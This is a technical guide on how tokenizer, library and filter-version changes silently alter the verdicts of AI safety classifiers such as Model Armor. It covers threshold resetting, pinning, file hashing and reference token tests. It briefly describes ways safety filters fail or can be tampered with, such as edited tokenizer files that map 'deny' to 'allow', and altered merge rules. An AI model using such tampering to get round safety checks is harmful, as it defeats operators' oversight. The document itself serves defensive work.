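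If the system under test is a language model that samples its answers, some verdicts will change by chance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that judging a model's refusals from one answer per prompt misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. At that rate, a single run of 500 prompts would misclassify 38, more than twice the 16 changes in the example. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two versions of Llama 3 the same multiple-choice questions ten times each. Comparing single answers missed 42% of the questions on which performance had reliably changed, and 25% of the changes it flagged were within the noise. A team should run the old system twice to see how many verdicts change by chance, and repeat each apparent new miss several times. A miss that occurs in only some runs may still be unacceptable if the request is dangerous enough.

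### Finding the first difference

To find the cause of a changed verdict, a team can follow the input through both systems and stop at the first difference:

| Compare | If this is the first difference, the likely cause is | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Text, after the template and any cuts | The template, a length limit or the harness | Make both systems process the same text, then run the test again |
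| Token IDs | The tokenizer's files, settings or library | Find out which split the model learned in training |
| Scores | The model's weights or the format of its numbers | Treat the change as a model update |
| Verdicts | The threshold or the code that reads the score | Compare the settings and look for empty answers |

The order of the checks matters because each stage uses the output of the one before it. A team that starts with the scores might retrain a classifier when the real problem is that the harness cut off the end of the message. The same comparison can show whether the harness matches the live system. It should cover passing tests as well as failing ones, since a stale test often passes.

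Token IDs are directly comparable only if each number stands for the same token in both versions. Sheng and Lu note that version 0.3 of Mistral 7B only added 768 tokens to the vocabulary of version 0.2, so the old IDs kept their meaning. The tokenizers of Llama 2 and Llama 3 are unrelated, so a team would have to compare the text each token represents. Customers of a hosted service may see only the text and the verdict, so they often can't locate the cause this precisely.

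With an open model whose vocabulary hasn't changed, a team can also give the new system the old token IDs directly. Suppose a harmful prompt's score has fallen from 0.61 to 0.44. If the old IDs bring it back to 0.61, the new split caused the fall, but if it stays at 0.44, something else did.

### When to re-set a threshold and when to replace a test

A new threshold is appropriate when the tokenizer is correct for the model and harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones, but the scores have shifted overall. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes that read a language model's internal activity, and kept each probe and its threshold fixed while the model changed. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts that the probe blocked rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Yet the probability that a random harmful prompt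 scored above a random harmless one, a common measure of a classifier's quality, hardly changed. That measure depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 0.2 to every score would not change it but would push many harmless prompts over the threshold.

In Shire and Kim's study, resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false-positive rate back to its target without new labels. For a target of 1% and 1,000 harmless prompts, a team would score them all with the new system and set the threshold at the tenth-highest score. The team then needs to check the rate on other harmless prompts and rerun the harmful ones, because a higher threshold can cause new misses. The study covered new models, not new tokenizers, but the same calculation works for any filter that compares a score with a threshold.

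If the new split is a mistake, the team should repair the tokenizer first, because a threshold set on faulty scores would be wrong again after the repair. A new threshold can't fix a classifier whose tokenizer is missing and which gives every message nearly the same score. If a fault affects only one language, changing a single shared threshold to fix it would also change the verdicts in all the others. A team can detect a fault like this by setting a separate limit for each group of tests. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter whose release depends on the largest drop in performance on any earlier scenario.

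A test needs replacing when its text no longer creates the situation it was written for. This applies to tuned strings whose token IDs have changed, passages placed at a particular token position, and texts meant to fill a window exactly. The replacement should recreate the situation under the new tokenizer, for example with a newly tuned string or a passage moved back across the point where the text is cut. A plainly worded harmful request doesn't depend on tokens in this way. If the filter begins to miss it, the test is still valid and the filter needs fixing, and changing the expected verdict to "allow" would only hide the miss.

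A repair can also fit the new tests too closely. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter whose developers split their examples before changing anything. They use one part to work out the change and the other to decide whether to accept it, and they keep near-duplicates in the same part. A team that uses the nine new misses to repair its filter should likewise judge the repair on different prompts of the same kind.

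## Pinning and testing a tokenizer

A safety suite reveals a tokenizer change only when the change alters a verdict. Pinning and reference token tests take fewer resources and work earlier. Pinning fixes the exact version of every file, library and model, so the tokenizer changes only when a team decides to change it. Reference token tests store texts with their expected token IDs and check for an exact match after every change. A team needs both because a pinned tokenizer can be wrong from the start, and the tests cover only the texts they include.

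### Self-hosted models

A team that runs its own models can fix every part that affects the split:

| Part | How to fix it | What could change otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Published files | Request one commit, not "main" | The owner can replace the merge rules |
| Local copies | Store a hash of each file and check it at every start | Someone can edit or delete a file |
| Libraries | Lock exact versions, including packages that other packages install | A patch release can change token IDs |
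| Chat template | Store and hash it with the tokenizer's files | Spaces, markers or the place of the system prompt can move |
| Unicode data | Run the same built package or container image on every machine | Two builds can classify a new character differently |

On Hugging Face, a revision can be a branch, a tag or a commit (a recorded state of all the files). Only the commit is immutable, according to a reply in *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*. Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* states that a request for a commit must use the full-length hash, not the seven-character short form.

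The pinned commit determines which files the library downloads, but those files can be damaged or edited afterwards. Hugging Face's `hf cache verify` command compares downloaded files with the checksums on its servers and exits with an error if they differ. The command can detect such changes, but it doesn't check whether anyone on the team approved the revision. The team needs its own list of approved hashes for that.

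*When Tokenizers Drift* (Verma and Zhang, October 2025), an article from the security company Trend Micro, recommends hashing four files: tokenizer.json, vocab.json, merges.txt and tokenizer_config.json. A reply in *The BPE pre-tokenizer was not recognized!* lists several more, including chat_template.jinja. Some models keep their chat template in that file, so changing the template would not affect any of the four hashes. Neither list includes Mistral's tekken.json. It is simpler to hash every file in the model's folder. The check should also fail if a file is missing, because a classifier can load without its vocabulary and still return scores.

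Each classifier needs its own list of hashes, locked libraries and tests. If it shares an installation with the main model, an upgrade for one also changes the other. For example, installing Transformers 5.0 to run a new language model could have removed the character table from an XLM-RoBERTa filter that shared the installation.

Fine-tuned models need an extra check because the training software may have rewritten or omitted tokenizer files. If training added no tokens, the reply recommends copying the files from the exact revision of the base model. If training did add tokens, copying the files would be a mistake because the model's weights would contain entries for tokens missing from those files.

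### Hosted models

Customers of a hosted model can pin the model version, the filter version and their own token limits. They should request a dated or numbered model, since a general name may be an alias that the provider later points at a newer one. Verma and Zhang rate the risk from large providers as low because these companies control their tokenizers and keep them stable, but that assessment holds only for customers who stay on one fixed version. Six months after their paper, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with a tokenizer that can produce 35% more tokens from the same text.

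Customers can also count the tokens in a set of fixed texts every day. The counts should match exactly, because a working tokenizer always gives the same count for the same text. If every text gains the same small number of tokens, the provider has probably added something around the message. If longer texts gain more, the tokenizer has probably changed.

Token counts work best as a test when short texts such as `'The'` and " Arthropoda" are counted one at a time, because in a single total for a long document, an increase in one place could cancel a decrease in another. Even exact counts miss a change that leaves the number of tokens the same, such as H plus AVING becoming HAV plus ING.

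### What a filter version fixes

Google Cloud's Model Armor screens prompts and answers for prompt injection and harmful content, and lets customers choose a version of its filters. Google Cloud's *Set the filter version* describes two main aliases. "Latest" is the newest version, which Google updates often, and "Stable" is the default. Customers who select an alias move to a new version whenever Google reassigns that alias, while those who select a numbered version, such as v3, are supposed to get "fixed, unchanged behavior".

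Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* and Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* show how this has worked in practice:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 May | Google introduces the choice of versions and releases v3 as Latest, with a new model for detecting prompt injection |
| 20 July | Google upgrades v3's filters for hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content |
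| 18 September | v3 becomes Stable in most regions, and v4 becomes Latest |
| 12 November | Google updates v4 to detect more prompt injections and jailbreaks |
| 17 December | Planned retirement of v2, and of v1 in most regions |

Both v3 and v4 therefore changed without a new version number within two months of release, while each was the Latest version. The history lists no change to v3 since it became Stable, so in practice the promise of fixed behaviour may apply only from that point. A team that wants an unchanging filter should choose a version that is already Stable and still rerun its tests regularly.

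The version also doesn't cover the service's filters for sensitive data and malicious web addresses. In August 2026 Google raised the input limit for several filters to 65,536 tokens without tying the change to a version. The prompt injection filter's limit had already risen from 2,000 tokens in May 2025 to 10,000 two months later. Each increase could change the verdict on a long message even if the classifier stayed the same. Google also changed how it translates non-English requests in March 2026, before customers could choose a version. An English-only test suite would not have tested that step.

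Pinning a Model Armor filter version is temporary. When a new version becomes Stable, the old one is retired after 90 days. If a customer's settings still specify a retired version, Model Armor uses the Stable one instead. A service pinned to v2 would switch to a newer filter after 17 December without anyone editing its settings. The retirement date can also change. In August, Google had planned it for 29 November.

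"Stable" can also mean different versions in different places. In Seoul, it still refers to v1. Each Model Armor response includes the version that produced it, so a team can log the version and send an alert when it changes.

### Choosing texts for a reference token test

The expected IDs in a reference token test must come from the tokenizer that the model's developer used in training. If a team had recorded them from Mistral's faulty tokenizer.json, the test would have passed while the fault remained and failed when Mistral corrected it. For that model, the right source is tekken.json, loaded with Mistral's library.

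The texts should cover the places where tokenizers have gone wrong before:

| Kind of text | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes | `'The'` at the very start | A contraction rule that cuts words |
| Mixed case | Amsterdam, amsterdam, AMSTERDAM | A normalizer that has stopped or started lower-casing |
| Digits | One to nine 3s in a row | A change in how the tokenizer groups digits |
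| Spaces | "Hello" after zero to four spaces, tabs, blank lines | An added, lost or merged space |
| Rare whole words | " Arthropoda", "Cửa Việt" | A change to the ignore_merges setting |
| Several scripts | हिन्दी, Khmer, Bulgarian, Chinese with an English word inside | Cuts at combining marks |
| Compatibility characters | The single character "ﬁ", a full-width "Ａ" | A missing table of replacements |
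| Emoji | Several emoji joined into one | Different handling of joining characters |
| Special-token spellings | The written form of an end marker, typed by a user | User text that turns into a control token |
| Message joins | Instructions ending in a full stop, then a message beginning "/home" | A changed template, or a token that crosses the join |

For the last two rows, the test has to run the whole conversation through the chat template. Encoding the user's text alone would miss a fault in how the software assembles messages.

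A small test set needs this kind of selection. If a fault affects one text in 10,000, a random sample of 46 texts has less than a 0.5% chance of including an affected text, while a sample of 30,000 has about a 95% chance. A team can therefore run a few dozen chosen texts at every start, which takes seconds, and encode a large sample of real text before each upgrade.

Similarly, llama.cpp's *test-tokenizer-random.py* compares the program's tokenizer with Hugging Face's on fixed texts, edge cases that developers found while debugging, and every entry in the vocabulary. It also generates 442,368 short strings around an apostrophe, including `a'Th`, which Mistral's two patterns split differently.

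This test treats Hugging Face's tokenizer as correct, so it can't detect a fault that both programs share. Its random Unicode texts also leave out any character that is unassigned in the installed version of Python, so with an old version they would never include recently added letters. Zhang and Cao's artificial tests missed a fault for a similar reason.

### How llama.cpp recognises a pre-tokenizer

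The llama.cpp converter uses a reference text for a different purpose, which is to work out which splitting rule a model needs. llama.cpp's *convert_hf_to_gguf_update.py*, in a copy from April 2026, generates the code for this check:

1. The converter loads the model's tokenizer with Transformers and encodes one fixed text.
2. It writes the resulting token IDs out as a list and computes the list's SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint of 64 characters.
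3. It looks for this fingerprint among those of known tokenizers.
4. If it finds a match, it writes the corresponding name, such as "llama-bpe", into the GGUF file. Otherwise it stops with an error.

The text contains runs of spaces and line breaks, emoji, sequences of one to eight 3s, Khmer, Chinese, Bulgarian, repeated punctuation, and contractions with odd capitals such as "We'Ve". The fingerprint changes if a single ID changes, but it doesn't show where the change is, so a team should store the full list of IDs for its own tests.

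A match is good evidence but not proof. According to a comment in the code, the method will "(hopefully)" give a unique identifier. The apostrophes in this text probably would not distinguish Mistral's two patterns, because each opening quotation mark follows a space and the contractions produce the same tokens either way. The Khmer might, since it contains combining marks.

Two tokenizers with the same splitting rule can also have different fingerprints, because the IDs depend on the vocabulary too. The Falcon-H1 models have four tokenizers and four fingerprints under one name. Another model has two fingerprints, with the comment "why?" beside them. The script downloads tokenizer files from "main", so one possible explanation is that the owner updated them.

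The script skips SentencePiece and Unigram tokenizers, so it could not have caught the missing character table in Transformers 5.0. It also doesn't normally recalculate the fingerprints of models already on its list. According to llama.cpp's *pre-tokenizer-hashes.yml*, the project's automatic fingerprint check runs when someone changes the conversion scripts, so a model's owner can change a tokenizer file without triggering it. A team that uses tokenizer files that someone else maintains should also run its tests on a schedule.

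A disabled test offers no protection. A 2024 copy of llama.cpp's *convert-hf-to-gguf-update.py* lists "Cửa Việt" among its test texts but disables it, with a note that Llama 3's tokenizer failed on it. The 2026 copy enables it again.

### An experiment with altered merge rules

Verma and Zhang tested how much harm a changed tokenizer file can do. They altered the tokenizer merge rules of five small models, including GPT-2 and Meta's OPT-125M, and left the weights unchanged. They ran the original and altered versions three times each on the same short texts. They withheld the details of the alteration for safety.

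The number of tokens per character rose by 100% to 128%. A window of 4,000 tokens that had held about 12,500 characters of English now held about 5,900. The slowest tokenization times also rose by 8% to 40%.

For GPT-2, Verma and Zhang also compared three languages:

| Language | Tokens per character, original | Altered | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.321 | 0.681 | 112% |
| Chinese | 0.460 | 0.984 | 114% |
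| Hindi | 0.875 | 1.531 | 75% |

The paper states that Chinese and Hindi had larger percentage increases than English, but its figures contradict this for Hindi and show almost no difference between Chinese and English. Hindi did have the largest absolute increase in tokens per character, because it started with the most.

The experiment shows that changing only the tokenizer file can double the cost of a request, but not how often this happens by accident. Trend Micro sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in publicizing the danger, and its researchers chose an alteration that would increase the token count. All five models had the same original ratio of 0.321, which suggests that they use the same or nearly the same tokenizer. The result is therefore closer to five trials on one tokenizer than to a survey of five tokenizers. Verma and Zhang did not measure refusals or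 filter verdicts in this experiment.

### File integrity and access

Tokenizer files are plain text, so anyone with write access to the repository or the local cache can also change them deliberately. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* gives an example in which the word "deny" is assigned the ID for "allow", so the model receives the opposite of what the user wrote. A reference token test would catch this only if one of its texts contained the altered word, whereas a file hash changes with any edit.

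NVIDIA recommends versioning and auditing tokenizer files and checking their integrity when the program runs. A check at download or during the build would miss a later edit, or a setting that directs the program to a different cache. The approved hashes should be stored where accounts with access to the cache can't change them. NVIDIA also advises logging tokens alongside text, because text logs alone may not reveal a tokenizer change.

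### Which checks catch which faults

Applied to the earlier cases, each check has gaps:

| Case | File hashes | Locked versions | Alarm at 10–15% more tokens per character | Reference token test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with Tokenizers 0.19.1 | Miss it | Prevent it | Misses it | Catches it with " Arthropoda" |
| Llama 3 GGUF file without a pre-tokenizer name | Miss it | No help | Probably misses it | Catches it if the IDs come from the original tokenizer |
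| Mistral Small 3.1 | Miss it | No help | Misses it | Catches it with `'The'` if the IDs come from tekken.json |
| Character table missing in Transformers 5.0 | Miss it | Prevent it until the upgrade | Misses it | Catches it with "ﬁ" |
| Classifier with a five-token vocabulary | Catch it if a missing file counts as a failure | No help | Misses it, because the count doesn't rise | Catches it |
| Verma and Zhang's altered merge rules | Catch them | No help | Catches them | Catches them |
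| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not available | A fixed model name prevents it | Catches it in most text | Not available, but exact counts help |
| Engine whose output depends on earlier texts | Miss it | No help | Misses it | Misses it in a freshly started program |

Comparing file hashes does not reveal the change in release 0.19.1, because both releases loaded the same tokenizer file but handled it differently. It does not reveal Mistral's error either, because the file was already wrong when Mistral published it and its hash did not change until the correction.

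The alarm in the fourth column follows Verma and Zhang, who advise teams to investigate when tokens per character drift by more than 10% to 15% on a fixed set of sentences. In Mistral's case, at most 1% of tokens differed, far below that threshold. A separate count for Hindi might have exceeded it, but only if the team had taken its baseline from the correct tokenizer. The tolerance suits live traffic, where messages vary from day to day, but is needlessly loose for fixed sentences.

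The fault in the last row needs a different method. A team can catch it by re-encoding a sample of live requests with a second engine, as Zhang and Cao do.

### The cost of pinning

Pinning preserves faults as well as correct behaviour. A team that locked Transformers 5.0 would still have had the fault after Hugging Face fixed the missing character table in version 5.3.0. A team that stays on an older Model Armor version doesn't get the improved jailbreak detection that Google added in v4.

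Pinning a tokenizer can delay security fixes. OSV's *CVE-2025-52566* (2025) describes a memory flaw in llama.cpp's tokenizer code before version b5721, with a severity of 8.6 out of 10. A team that had pinned an older build to keep its token IDs stable would have kept the flaw.

Leaving everything unpinned would be worse for a safety filter, because its behaviour could change without anyone testing it. A better compromise is to pin every part and set a date to review it, with a faster process for security fixes. Reference token tests make this practical. If a repaired build returns the same token IDs for every stored text and for a large sample of real text, the team has good evidence that the repair didn't change how text is split and can install the build quickly. If some IDs differ, the team knows which texts to examine first.

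### A repair can work for the wrong reason

Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Act As a Real Researcher*, include a tokenizer upgrade among 82 tasks for AI agents. In the scenario, a team moves from Transformers 4.31.0 to 4.38.0, and its Llama 2 chat model begins to answer "What is the capital of France?" with "France France France". The weights and the prompt are the same as before, but three tokenizer settings have changed:

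| Setting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Side on which the tokenizer adds padding | Right | Left |
| Padding token | None | The token that marks the end of a text |
| "Legacy" handling of spaces | On | Off |

Padding is filler that makes the prompts in a batch equally long. The agents have to explain the failure and propose a fix without running the code. An acceptable fix goes back to padding on the right with the "unknown" token as filler, or makes an equivalent change. Of the 20 combinations of model and agent software, 55% passed.

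Restoring all three settings would bring back the old tokenization and padding whichever setting had caused the fault, so the repair can succeed even if the explanation is wrong. The two answers that Wang and colleagues compare disagree on a central point, the attention mask, which marks the tokens the model should ignore. According to the answer that passed, the mask correctly excludes the padding, but according to the one that failed, the mask includes it. They can't both be right, yet Wang and colleagues call the diagnoses "essentially the same". They attribute the failure to the answer breaking off before it reached the fix, and to the test checking for particular phrases.

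Both explanations also depend on padding, which a prompt sent alone normally doesn't need. If the program added none, the cause must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the handling of spaces. A team that wrongly blamed left padding might keep using right padding when it started to process prompts in batches. Right padding can spoil a batch of prompts of different lengths, because the model may continue from the filler instead of the last word.

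To test the diagnosis, a team can print the token IDs and the mask for the failing prompt under both versions, then restore the old settings one at a time. If restoring only the old handling of spaces fixes the answer, padding was not the cause.

### Releasing a new version

A planned change to a tokenizer, a library or a filter can go through four steps:

1. **Compare.** The team lists every changed file and package, runs the reference token tests, and encodes a large sample of real text with both versions, separately for each language. If IDs differ, someone finds out which split the model learned in training.
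2. **Run both versions side by side.** The new version processes copies of live messages while the old one continues to make the decisions. The team compares their verdicts message by message and reruns the safety suite.
3. **Approve.** A named person accepts the remaining differences and records the reason. The new hashes, expected IDs, thresholds, token limits and lists of blocked IDs go into the same release as the tokenizer.
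4. **Keep a way back.** The team stores the complete old installation until the new one has run for long enough to show rare faults.

With Model Armor, the second step can use the Latest version in a test environment while the live service stays on Stable. Google recommends Latest for testing, but the version may change during the comparison, so the team should record the date of each run as well as the version number.

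Rolling back a tokenizer can require the old library as well as the old tokenizer file. Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* explains that the cache keeps earlier revisions when it downloads a new one, so the old files usually remain on the machine unless someone deletes them. But the cache doesn't contain the old library, which matters because the 0.19.1 change came from the library. Saving a container image with the files, packages and settings is safer. After a rollback, the service should also re-encode any text whose token IDs it stored under the new version, because the old version may split that text differently.

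Hosted services limit rollback to earlier versions. Google doesn't let customers create new Model Armor configurations with a version that has moved from Stable to Legacy status. A team should therefore keep its old configuration until it has approved the new one, and finish comparing them before Google retires the old version.
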